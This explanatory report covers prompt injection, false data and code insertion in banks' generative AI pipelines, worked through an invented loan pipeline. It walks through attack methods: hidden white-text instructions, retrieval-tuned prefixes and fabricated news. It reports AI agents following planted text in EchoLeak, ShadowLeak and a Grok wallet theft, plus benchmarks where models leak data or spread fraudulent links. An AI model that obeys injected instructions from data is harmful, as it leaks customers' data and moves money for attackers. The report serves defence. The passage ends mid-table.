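# Prompt injection and malicious code in banks' generative AI data pipelines, and the isolation, validation and bypass controls against them

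## How banks feed data to generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces new content, chiefly text and computer code, from material that a person or another program supplies. Banks use it to read loan applications, summarise research, answer questions from staff and write software, and some let it act on the bank's systems. Much of the data for these uses comes from outside the bank, in customers' emails and documents, market news, and records and software components from other firms. Anyone who can write to one of these sources has some influence over what the AI produces. An attacker can use that influence to mislead the system or to run code inside the bank.

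Banks have always received documents from strangers, including forged accounts. With generative AI, software reads a document first and passes its output to other software, sometimes before any employee has looked at the document.

### The loan pipeline, step by step

This report explains the attacks and defences using an invented loan pipeline at a bank that lends to small companies. An applicant emails its accounts as a PDF (step 1), and software extracts the text (step 2). A search adds the bank's lending policy and recent news about the company (step 3). A model then drafts a credit memo for a credit officer to work from and writes a database query (step 4). A tool records the result and can change the company's credit limit (step 5).

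*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation paper from the Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates financial regulators, describes a regional commercial bank that already uses an "AI Approver Assistant" to extract figures from small firms' financial documents and draft the narrative that supports a credit decision. Preparing a preliminary proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes.

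At step 1 the applicant writes the data, but its accountant or anyone who has broken into either one's mailbox could also write it. The bank's mail system may scan the file for known malware, but it doesn't check whether the accounts are honest before passing them to the extraction software.

The software at step 2 has to reconstruct the text, because a PDF file mostly describes where to place characters and images on a page. It has to work out the reading order, decide which figure belongs to which column and, if the applicant sent a scan, recognise the characters in a picture. The applicant supplies the content, but the company that made the software determines how it is converted to text. The next component receives a string of text, usually without the type size, colour and much of the layout that a human reader would see.

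Step 3 is retrieval, fetching documents from a store or the web and adding them to the model's context. The context is all the text a model receives before it answers, whoever wrote it. Retrieval software commonly cuts documents into passages, scores each one by how close its meaning is to the question, and adds the best matches. Bank staff wrote the lending policy and journalists wrote the news, though the applicant may have written any item that began as a press release. By the end of this step, the context is one long text containing the bank's instructions for drafting a memo, the extracted accounts, some paragraphs of policy and a few news items.

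Step 4 uses a language model, a system that continues the text it receives by repeatedly adding a small piece that is likely to follow everything before it. That text may include instructions, documents and the model's own earlier output. In the loan pipeline, the model produces a memo and a database query. A credit officer reads the memo and may doubt it, but the database runs any valid query that the pipeline's permissions allow.

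Step 5 relies on a tool, an external function that the model can call, such as one that queries a database, sends an email or makes a payment. The model writes a request in an agreed format, naming the function and the values to use, and conventional software carries it out, so the model doesn't change the bank's records itself. No outsider writes directly to the data at this step, but the model has just processed the applicant's PDF and the day's news, which could influence its request.

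The steps described so far run in a fixed order. If the bank instead lets the model decide whether to search for more news, query the database again or raise the limit immediately, the system becomes an agent. An agent is a language model that is connected to tools and can choose its own steps towards a goal. After each tool call, software adds the result to the context and the model chooses the next step. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) also includes learning from feedback and adapting to a changing environment in its definition. Agents are harder to secure because nobody can list in advance which texts they will read or what they will do after reading them.

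The loan pipeline has several trust boundaries, which are points where data pass from a party the bank does not control into a system that acts on them.

| Data | Who can write to them | What acts on them next | Trust boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emailed PDF | Applicant, its accountant, anyone inside their mailboxes | Extraction software | Yes |
| 2. Extracted text | Applicant (content); software supplier (conversion) | Retrieval and the model | Yes, if an outside supplier's service does the conversion |
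| 3. Policy and news | Bank staff (policy); publishers and the companies they cover (news) | The model | Yes for news, no for policy |
| 4. Memo and query | The model, drawing on its whole context | Credit officer; database | Yes, if an outside company runs the model |
| 5. Result and credit limit | The model, through the tool | The bank's lending records | No, though outsiders' text has shaped the request |

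A bank that guards only the points where data enter from outside would leave step 5 (the last row) unprotected, even though money is at stake in that step.

### Why such streams are hard to police

A payment message has fixed fields, so a program can reject a letter where it expects an amount. Annual reports, emails and news stories have no such rules for a program to check. They arrive as PDFs, spreadsheets, web pages and scans, each of which needs its own software to open. The model uses the meaning of the sentences, which a malware scanner doesn't test.

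Using many suppliers adds to the difficulty, because a bank often knows little about the components it buys. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published their fourth survey on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems they had bought. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). A contract can settle who pays after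 a failure, but the bank learns little from it about how an extraction service handles an unusual file.

The pipeline also rewrites the data. Extraction strips the layout, retrieval picks out passages, and the model condenses forty pages of accounts into a two-page memo. A filter that looks for particular wording in the original may miss the same content in the memo. The memo also may not record who each sentence came from. FinRegLab's *From Innovation to Impact* (2026) summarises a November 2025 symposium where speakers stressed data provenance (the record of where data came from) for this kind of system. They also described how hard data problems become for companies that have grown over decades, with separate data stores, old systems and complicated processes.

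Ordinary errors give an attacker some cover too. The approver assistant in the Financial Stability Board's paper reached "over 80%" accuracy in extracting financial data. That may be good enough for a draft that a person checks, but it leaves room for a fair number of honest mistakes, and further down the pipeline a misread figure looks the same as a planted one. (The bank also reported that the assistant matched manual reviewers in spotting inconsistencies and possible fraud in every test case, which is reassuring as far as the test cases go.)

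Lastly, one component's output becomes another's input, and the chain can loop. If the loan pipeline files its memo in the bank's document store, retrieval may fetch that memo as an internal document when the company applies again a year later. A claim from the applicant's PDF then appears to come from the bank itself. A real system has a similar loop. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank whose agent watches for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to catch them. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. The behaviour of customers, including fraudsters, therefore shapes the rules that screen later customers. The bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect.

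### What banks use these systems for now

Of the 196 UK firms that answered the October survey, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though the mix of respondents and the questions had changed. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported. AI systems were concentrated in large firms, with the top ten respondents holding 43% of all systems and 62% of the high-materiality ones, according to Lewis Silkin. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 81% of surveyed financial firms worldwide were adopting AI at some level, with 40% of industry respondents at an advanced stage.

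Much of the work is internal. Operations and IT are the largest area in the UK survey, at about 31% of systems, and the most common agents help with office productivity and coding. But a good deal of the work combines outside text with the bank's own records, as the loan pipeline does. One global bank in the Financial Stability Board's paper feeds news, research reports and internal knowledge bases into a platform that helps corporate relationship managers write proposals. The bank expected to roll it out to about 3,500 of them in its 2026 financial year. An insurer's system takes incoming emails with client details and drafts a preliminary underwriting assessment in about 45 seconds. The underwriting process handles about 4,000 requests a month. According to FinRegLab, the US lender Affirm uses generative AI to develop measures for credit underwriting and to write notices explaining why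 it turned applicants down.

How far banks let these systems decide or act is less clear, and two reports from 2026 appear to conflict. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee monitors risks to the UK financial system as a whole. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* reports "little evidence" that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as credit and insurance underwriting, or in core trading and investment. One main reason was that firms judged such systems too hard to interpret and predict for the gains to outweigh the risks. In November 2026, Reuters reported, in a story carried by the Hindustan Times, that all the major US banks deploy agents in wealth management, payments, transactions and other corporate functions.

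The two statements cover different countries and are eight months apart, and the committee expected adoption to grow, perhaps quickly. Timing can't fully explain the contrast, because Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. The larger difference is what each source counts. The committee asked whether advanced AI makes the most important decisions in a way that could threaten the financial system, while Reuters listed the business areas where agents are present. A bank whose payments department uses an agent to sort customer queries fits both descriptions.

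The October survey shows the same pattern within a single group of firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the results, gives the breakdown for the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire:

- 80% had agents that support human decisions.
- 46% had agents that carry out actions within preset rules.
- 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions only.
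- 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy.

No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one of the sensitive tasks: executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. These figures are self-reported and cover only the firms that took part. The word "agent" is also used loosely, as the first line of the list suggests. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating banks' adoption claims sceptically, partly because the term has no clear definition.

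Banks also use older forms of AI. The Financial Stability Board notes that several banks already let machine-learning models approve or decline credit cards, car loans and requests for a higher credit line. These models typically work on numbers in fixed fields, so a false figure can distort their decisions, but a written instruction generally cannot.

The evidence suggests that steps 1 to 4 of the loan pipeline resemble current practice, while letting a model change a credit limit, as in step 5, is ahead of what most banks do. That gap may be closing, since the FCA says that firms are moving from experimenting with agents to deploying them, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The committee's finding is less reassuring for security than for financial stability, because a credit officer who makes the final decision from a model-drafted memo can still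 be influenced by whatever the applicant managed to get into it.

### What an attacker might want

The most direct aim is to steal money by raising a credit limit, drawing the funds and disappearing. An attacker might instead want data, for instance by getting the query at step 4 to return other customers' records. A struggling company may only want a loan on terms that its real accounts wouldn't support. Others may want to disrupt the bank by corrupting its lending records or forcing it to switch off the pipeline.

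The Bank of England warned in 2025 that financial firms' own use of AI could create weaknesses for attackers to exploit. By November 2026, its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to financial stability, partly because agents had become more sophisticated. DIGIT reports that 57% of firms in the October survey rated the current risk of attackers exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% gave that rating for the next one to three years. These figures cover attacks that criminals carry out with AI as well as attacks on banks' own AI, so they don't isolate the risk to a system like the loan pipeline.

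An attacker can pursue these aims through the data by inserting any of three kinds of material. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. Spurious data are false or distorted content that contains no instructions but changes the model's conclusions. In code insertion, the attacker gets code of their choice to run through the model's output, a file that executes when software loads it, or a software component.

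## Instructions hidden in data: prompt injection

Suppose the applicant in the loan pipeline adds an instruction to its accounts, in white letters on a white page, for any software that reads the file to call the company low-risk. A credit officer who opens the PDF sees nothing unusual. The extraction software copies the instruction with the rest of the text, and the model at step 4 receives it in the same block of text as the bank's instructions. If the memo describes the company as low-risk because of the hidden instruction, the applicant has carried out a prompt injection.

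Prompt injection works because the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) from everything in its context, whoever wrote it. A language model does not inherently distinguish between data and instructions, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

Developers can put markers around each document, and model makers can train a model to give the operator's instructions priority. Both measures make an injection harder, but neither adds a separate mechanism to check that an instruction came from someone entitled to give it. The markers are only more text in the model's input, and training only changes how likely the model is to follow instructions in the marked document.

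### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Bank security teams have dealt with an older attack, SQL injection, for decades. Programs use the SQL language to send commands to a database. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types in the "name" field straight into a SQL command, the visitor can type SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. An attacker can sometimes read or change an entire database this way.

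Parameterised queries stop the attack. The program sends the database a command with blanks in it, and the database parses the command. The program supplies the visitor's text separately, as a value for one of the blanks, so the database can't treat any of it as part of the command.

A language model has no equivalent of the slot that a parameterised query reserves for data. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. He suggests viewing the model as a "confused deputy", a component that someone with fewer powers tricks into using its powers for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". On this view, a bank can make injections less likely and limit the damage they do, but if it can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task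 may not be suitable for a language model.

This forecast is based on how current models work, and some researchers have tried to build the missing separation between instructions and data. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called StruQ, which passes instructions and data through separate channels and trains the model to respect the difference. It cut the success rate of injections to under 2%. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 87%. Real attempts are rarely independent, and a bank might notice the failures, but a low success rate is still much weaker protection than a rule that the database always enforces.

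David C also fears that firms will repeat the history of SQL injection. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites whose owners had done little about the risk. Firms could similarly build generative AI into most of their applications before dealing with prompt injection.

### Four forms, and how jailbreaking differs

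FS-ISAC is the body through which financial firms share information about cyber threats. Its *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024) classifies injections mainly by how the text reaches the model. Four of the forms it lists matter for the loan pipeline.

| Form | How the attacker's text gets in | Example in the loan pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The attacker types it to the model | A dishonest employee enters instructions in the drafting system |
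| Indirect | The model receives it in data from a third party | The applicant's PDF or a news story contains an instruction |
| Stored | The attacker has compromised a database that the model retrieves from | Someone alters the bank's copy of its lending policy |
| Recursive | One model's output contains an instruction for another model | The memo carries an instruction to a second model that checks it |

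In a direct injection, the attacker is usually the person using the model. An indirect injection can affect someone the attacker has no access to, such as the credit officer, so it is the main concern when a bank processes outsiders' documents.

The same injection can also take several of these forms in turn. The applicant's line of white text starts as an indirect injection. If the memo repeats it and another model reads the memo, it becomes a recursive injection. If retrieval later fetches the filed memo, the line behaves like a stored injection, although nobody had to break into the document store to put it there.

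FS-ISAC sorts the goals of indirect injections into availability, integrity, privacy and abuse. In the loan pipeline, an attacker could try to stop the model from finishing its memos (availability), make it summarise the accounts wrongly (integrity), get it to disclose another customer's records (privacy) or use it for another purpose, such as sending fraudulent emails (abuse). FS-ISAC also lists injections that result in database commands or code being run, which belong under code insertion.

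People often use "jailbreaking" to mean prompt injection, but FS-ISAC reserves the term for a deliberate and lasting escape from a model's safety mechanisms, after which the attacker can get forbidden content without further tricks. A jailbreak gets a model to do something its maker or operator forbids, such as writing malware, whereas an injection gets it to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them, and the action itself may be ordinary. The tool at step 5 is meant to raise credit limits, so training a model to refuse harmful requests may do little to stop an applicant from using an injection to get a higher limit.

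### From the PDF to the model's context

For the white line to raise the applicant's credit limit, four things have to happen. The line has to survive extraction and reach the model's context, the model has to follow it, and a tool has to be able to carry out the request. The chance of success is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

P(success) = P(survives extraction) × P(reaches the context) × P(model follows it) × P(tool carries it out)

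A bank can protect itself by making any one of these very small. The published figures come from different systems, so multiplying them wouldn't give a usable estimate for a particular bank, but they show where an attacker is likely to have difficulty.

Text extraction offers little protection against hidden instructions. Software that reads the character codes in a PDF will normally copy white text like any other text, though software that recognises letters from an image of the page would probably miss it. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, includes less obvious methods such as zero-width characters and look-alike letters. These can get past safety filters because programs differ in how they clean up and split text.

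Extracting plain text from a web page may even help the attacker. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) took 100 different injections from real web pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. They gave each model every page in four formats: plain text, HTML (the page's code), the raw server response and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on snapshots and 0.2% on raw responses.

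The researchers think this is because the other formats preserve signs that the text is hidden, while plain text makes it look like ordinary content. Part of the gap, though, arose because about a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw-response runs failed when the page was too long for the model. Only 3.5% of the snapshot runs failed, so the difference between snapshots and plain text is probably due to the format. Step 2 of the loan pipeline also produces plain text, so it seems likely to have the same effect.

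An applicant can easily get malicious text into the model's context, because the pipeline includes the applicant's accounts in every run. A news story enters the context only if a search retrieves it. Most earlier experiments skipped retrieval by placing the malicious text directly in the context. Chang, Bao and colleagues tested retrieval in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (January 2026), using 11 public document collections, including one on finance. They chose 100 questions for each collection, added one malicious item per question and checked whether the search returned it among the top five results.

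The malicious text never appeared in the search results on its own, because an instruction to a language model has little in common with a question about, say, opening a bank account. This kind of search uses an embedding model to turn the question and each document into lists of numbers, then compares them to measure how close they are in meaning.

The researchers then added a short prefix, usually about ten tokens, tuned by trial and error to improve the match. With it, the search returned the malicious item almost every time on most collections. On the harder ones, a prefix of around 15 tokens typically raised the retrieval rate above 80%. Tuning the prefix required no knowledge of the other documents and cost as little as $0.21 per question.

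The attack was harder when many genuine documents answered the question well, because a planted item has to match the question better than the fifth-best genuine document. A small company applying for a loan may have had almost no press coverage, so a planted item would have few documents to outrank. The loan pipeline probably also uses much the same question for every applicant, which makes it easier to guess.

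An attacker may not need the tuned prefix. Chang and colleagues also tried copying the user's question in front of the malicious text, in tests on an archive of real company emails. In three out of four single-agent tasks, the search then returned the text every time. A press release about the applicant is already on topic, so an instruction hidden in it could reach the model's context with little extra text to aid retrieval.

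The tuned attack works best when the attacker knows which embedding model the bank uses. A prefix tuned on one small open model succeeded only 10% of the time against OpenAI's. The researchers didn't test systems that combine embedding search with keyword matching or rank the results a second time, and they acknowledge that either might reduce the risk.

### Does the model follow the text?

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, is a common way to measure this. It puts an agent in a simulated workplace, travel agency, messaging system or bank and gives it ordinary tasks, such as handling a payment or summarising a statement. Some of the data its tools return contains an attacker's instruction. The benchmark records how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack, and how often it does what the attacker wanted (the attack success rate). It has 97 user tasks and 629 security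 tests. The banking part has 11 tools, 16 user tasks and nine attack goals.

Alizadeh and colleagues used the banking tasks to test whether an agent would leak personal data it came across while working for a customer. They planted text disguised as an important message from the customer, with instructions to email details to an outside address. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks succeeded around 20% of the time against most models and 40% of the time against Llama 4. Most models' task completion rates also fell by 15 to 50 percentage points under attack.

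The results depended heavily on what the planted text asked for. When it asked for personal details but no password, it succeeded 93% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When it asked only for a password, it failed every time with every model except Llama 4. Asking for a password together with other details often got the other details, and leaking an account balance and a home address would still be serious for a bank. The researchers attribute this pattern to safety training, which made the models less likely to reveal passwords but didn't stop them from following planted instructions.

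When the researchers extended the test to 48 banking tasks, the average rate fell to around 15%. It was highest when the user's task involved extracting data or authorising something, apparently because the attack resembled the work the agent was already doing. This suggests a higher risk for the loan pipeline, which normally extracts data and passes them on.

Khodayari and colleagues found much lower rates in their summarising test, of 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed-source ones, averaged over all four formats. The two studies are compatible because the attacks differed. Alizadeh and colleagues tailored theirs to the situation, naming the customer and the model, and gave the agent an email tool. The injections from the web were mostly generic lines aimed at any software that might read them. A loan applicant has good reason to put more effort into an attack.

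A model can also identify a malicious instruction and follow it anyway, as happened in six runs across the whole experiment. The closed-source models pointed out the injected text in 25.1% of runs.

These percentages are out of date for a bank that buys a model in late 2026, because the models in the banking study came out between 2023 and 2025 and their successors are far more capable. More capable models are not necessarily safer. In the email tests by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4o was more cautious than the smaller GPT-4o mini about text that looked harmful, such as a request to run a script, but it was better at routine office work. When the planted text contained an instruction to email a fraudulent link to all of the user's contacts, GPT-4o did so in at least 92% of runs with the tuned attacks, compared with between 58% and 84% for GPT-4o mini. A bank would have to test the model it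 plans to use with its own documents and tools, because none of these figures measure its current risk.

### Injections already on the web

The loan pipeline reads news from the web, so it matters how often web pages contain injections. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches by hand and by group to exclude tutorials and news articles about the subject. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, including some found through two other search services. The crawl alone had 9,676 affected pages, about eight in every million.

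Many website owners used the injections to keep AI crawlers away, telling them to produce nonsense or not to reuse the content. Others were trying to detect bots. Only 13 injections tried to extract data. The closest parallel to a dishonest loan applicant was a group of 1,521 that tried to manipulate reputations, for example by telling a model to write only a positive review or to treat the page as an authoritative source. A group of 48, which overlaps with the 1,521, promoted job candidates.

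About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. Roughly half were in the technical headers that accompany a page, and a pipeline that keeps only the article's text would discard those. A bank's retrieval software would therefore take in fewer injections than the total count.

In other ways, the total is too low. The search looked for known phrases, mostly in English, so it would miss injections in new wording. It would also miss injections on pages that a website shows to AI agents but not to crawlers. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. The survey can't show how many injections arrive in documents emailed to banks, since those documents never appear on the public web.

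### What an injected instruction can reach

If the model follows the white line, the damage depends on what the rest of the pipeline lets it do. Without step 5, the applicant can influence only the memo and the database query, and a credit officer may catch a strange memo. The same line could raise the credit limit if the pipeline includes step 5. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

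Even a tool that can't move money can be useful to an attacker. EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security discovered in 2025, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the steps. The attacker sent an ordinary email containing instructions. Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions, fetched other company data and put that data into a request to an address the attacker could monitor. The victim didn't have to click on anything. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls this the first real-world zero-click prompt injection against a production system of this kind.

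In a widely sold product, EchoLeak got past every obstacle that the loan pipeline's white line would face. Its last step required only that the assistant could send a request to an outside address. FS-ISAC had already described a similar route in February 2024, in which a chatbot's answer includes an invisible image whose web address carries the user's data to a third party. The loan pipeline could leak data in the same way if the software that displays the credit memo loads remote images.

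Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. EchoLeak is evidence that such an attack can work in a real product, but Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers.

ShadowLeak, another demonstration in 2025, hid an instruction in an email to get ChatGPT's research agent to send out data from a user's inbox. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer might have found no trace of it on its own computers. OpenAI had fixed the problem by early August. A bank that runs its pipeline on a supplier's service could miss a similar leak for the same reason.

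Real money left a wallet in May 2026. Bankr is a service that lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing messages to a bot, including public posts on the social network X. It automatically creates a wallet for each X account that interacts with it, and one of those accounts belonged to Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026), the theft on May 4 went roughly as follows:

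1. The attacker reportedly sent Grok's wallet a membership token that expanded what the wallet could do.
2. The attacker posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it.
3. Grok replied publicly in plain English, tagging Bankr's bot and asking it to send tokens to a particular wallet.
4. The bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and transferred 3 billion tokens, worth somewhere between $155,000 and $200,000.

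Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds had come back. The attacker's original post has disappeared, so its exact wording is unknown. But Bankr, quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, agreed that a prompt injection led Grok to issue the transfer instruction.

This was a recursive injection. Grok did little more than translate a puzzle and pass on the answer, which would have been harmless if no other system had been set up to act on its replies. The bot could spend money but had no reliable way to distinguish commands that originated with Grok from text that a stranger had fed to Grok. An earlier version of the bot had ignored all replies from Grok for this reason. The developers left that protection out when they rewrote the software, and they have since added a stronger one.

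A laboratory experiment suggests why chains of models are risky. Chang and colleagues planted an email asking GPT-4o to run a harmful script. With their tuned attacks, a single agent ran the script in 2% to 4% of runs, compared with 72% to 80% for a team of agents. They suggest this is because the agent that ran the code received the request from a teammate and never saw the suspicious email. In the loan pipeline, a model that checks the memo without seeing the original PDF would be in a similar position.

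Bankr's second loss that month is weaker evidence of prompt injection. On May 19, Bankr said that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets, and The Merkle (2026) put the loss at $170,000 or more. Bankr's bot attributed that theft to the interaction with Grok too. However, *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (QuillAudits, 2026) lists a Bankr loss of the same size among thefts that used compromised keys. Until someone publishes a fuller account, only the May 4 theft is a clear case of prompt injection.

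### Injection or advocacy?

The applicant's PDF might contain the sentence "reviewers should note our strong cash flow", in ordinary black type. A credit officer would recognise this as the salesmanship companies have always used with lenders, even though it tells the reader to do something and reaches the model through data from outside the bank.

An attacker can phrase an order as a statement, for instance by claiming that the bank has already approved applications of this type, so grammar doesn't settle the question. Hidden text is good evidence that the writer wanted to reach the software rather than the credit officer, as in David C's example of a CV with a hidden line instructing a recruiter's model to approve it. But visible text can influence a model too. The writer's intention isn't decisive either, since a model might act on a sentence that an honest finance director wrote for human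 readers.

Whether this counts as prompt injection under the definition depends on whose instructions the model follows. Suppose the bank has told the model to assess the company's cash flow, debts and trading history against the lending policy. If the model notes in its memo that the applicant emphasises its cash flow, and still makes the full assessment, it has treated the sentence as information. If it dwells on cash flow and skips over the debts because of the sentence, the applicant has partly replaced the bank's instructions with its own.

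The bank can't tell from one memo which of these happened. To find out, it could run the same application many times with the original sentence and many times with "our cash flow is strong", which makes the same claim without an instruction. A consistent difference between the two sets of memos would mean that the model was responding to the instruction.

In October 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, using shopping, travel and work decisions instead of loans. A GPT-5 assistant helped a simulated user choose among three options. The provider of one option could add text for the assistant to read, but couldn't change the facts about any option or see the user's private information. The added text was neutral in one version, while in the other it contained instructions to focus on the provider's option, connect it to the user's needs and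 offer help with the next steps.

The instructions made users more likely to choose the provider's option in all 18 combinations of environment and simulated user. The average increases in the three environments were 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points. The users were language models, so the figures don't predict how people would behave, and the provider's text was far more forceful than the applicant's sentence. Still, the experiment shows that an outsider can steer an assistant's advice without changing the facts about the options.

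Wang and colleagues distinguish permission to publish content from authority to direct the agent, and the same distinction applies to lending. An applicant may argue its case in its accounts as strongly as it likes, but it has no authority to direct the bank's model. On its face, "reviewers should note our strong cash flow" is advocacy, and a filter that blocked it would also block many honest applications. It works as an injection only if the model gives it authority that the bank never granted, which could happen without an attacker. If the bank's comparison finds that both wordings improve the memo equally, the model is responding to the claim about cash flow, and the bank needs to check whether that claim is true.

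## False data that contain no instructions

Suppose the applicant's accounts falsely state that its cash flow is strong. This claim is spurious data rather than a prompt injection because it contains no instructions. The model does what the bank asked when it uses the accounts as evidence, but the memo is still wrong.

Scanning for hidden commands doesn't detect false data that contain none. Training a model to ignore outsiders' instructions doesn't help either, because the attacker relies on the bank's own instructions, which tell the model to base its memo on the accounts and the news.

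### A planted story about the applicant's main customer

Say the applicant makes packaging and earns 60% of its revenue from one food company, whose contract ends this year. The applicant has £1.2 million a year available for repayments of £0.8 million, so it can cover them 1.5 times. Without the food company it would have £0.5 million, or about 0.6 times the repayments. The bank's policy requires at least 1.25 times.

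The accounts are honest, but a director pays a press-release service to publish a false story that the food company has renewed its contract for five years. The story names both companies, so retrieval adds it to the context. The memo then reports the renewal, cites the story and relies on the ratio of 1.5, instead of warning that the applicant may be unable to repay if the contract lapses. Every figure from the accounts is correct, and a credit officer who opens the story sees ordinary business news. A phone call to the food company would expose the lie, but nothing in the memo indicates that one is needed.

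The experiment closest to this example concerns forecasts instead of loans. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) used 183 questions about share prices and 308 about sports, politics and economic releases. For each question, a separate model wrote a news report of an invented event that favoured one answer. The reports contained no instructions. The hypothetical attacker knew the question but had no access to the forecasting model or its searches.

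When the researchers placed the invented report at the top of the context, it reversed 82% of the share forecasts that had pointed the other way, and 74% of the forecasts on the other questions. Some of these reversals were due to chance, since 17% of such share forecasts also reversed when the researchers reran the system without the report. But the invented report changed 64% of decisions on shares, compared with 22% for a genuine article in the same position, so most of the effect came from the false claim. The models were fairly recent, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.

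The report was much less certain to reach the context. Four systems that made a single forecast from five passages retrieved it in 2% to 4% of runs, and a fifth, which combined keyword matching with a search by meaning, retrieved it in 15%. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions. These run many searches per question and retrieved the report in about 90% of runs. More searching therefore made exposure more likely, though it also diluted the report among more genuine articles. With the report in the context, one of these systems reversed 54% of opposing forecasts, compared with 80% for the simpler systems.

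The effect was also weaker for longer-term forecasts. On a separate set of share questions, the report reversed 72% of opposing forecasts for the next seven days but 54% for the next 30. This decline may not carry over to lending, even though loans last for years, because a contract renewal affects repayments for as long as the contract runs, whereas a single event often matters less to a share price after a month.

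Average accuracy did not reveal the attack. The simpler systems got the direction of share prices right 48% of the time without the false report and 52% with it. But accuracy fell from 50% to 15% where the report pointed the wrong way, and rose from 46% to 86% where it pointed the right way. A bank that monitored only the average quality of its memos could miss a similar pattern, and it might take years to find out which loans were bad.

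### Three places where false data can enter

The story about the food company arrived through a live feed. False data can also enter through the document store the bank searches or the examples used to train the model.

| Place of entry | Who can write there | How long the effect lasts | How the bank undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning data | Web publishers, data suppliers, contractors, bank staff | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Return to an earlier model or train again on clean data |
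| Retrieval store | Bank staff, and outsiders whose documents the bank files | Until someone corrects or removes the document | Remove it and review the decisions that used it |
| Live feed | Anyone who can publish a story, post or press release | While searches still return the item | Block the item and review the decisions that used it |

A false claim can spread from one part of the pipeline to another. If the bank files the memo about the packaging company, the false claim about the renewal enters the retrieval store and stays there even if the bank removes the press release. If the bank later trains a model on old memos, the claim may enter the training data too.

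An attacker who can write to the store can also discredit the documents already in it. *ToxicRAG* (2026) reproduces the method of an earlier attack, CorruptRAG, in which a planted document describes the correct answer as outdated and presents a false one as newly confirmed. A model that prefers recent information, as it usually should, may then reject the correct answer even if the true document is still in the store.

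### Experiments on trading agents

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how often false information changes a trading decision. Their main agent was a short program built around GPT-4o-mini. Each trading day it received prices, technical indicators, its current holdings and news, then chose to buy, sell or hold. They tested it on 15 US stocks and collected about 10,000 decisions, including those from follow-up experiments.

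They counted an attack as successful if it changed the action or the number of shares in any way. In 150 runs without an attack, nothing changed, so random variation can't explain the results. They tried five types of false input:

| Type | What the agent receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fact poisoning | A concrete false event, such as a chief executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| Structured signal | An invented panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
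| Coordinated sources | One conclusion that several sources appear to have reached separately | 61.6% |
| Selective evidence | A few chosen indicators, and an instruction to decide on them alone | 52.5% |
| Sentiment narrative | A claim that opinion about the stock has turned, with no facts | 50.7% |

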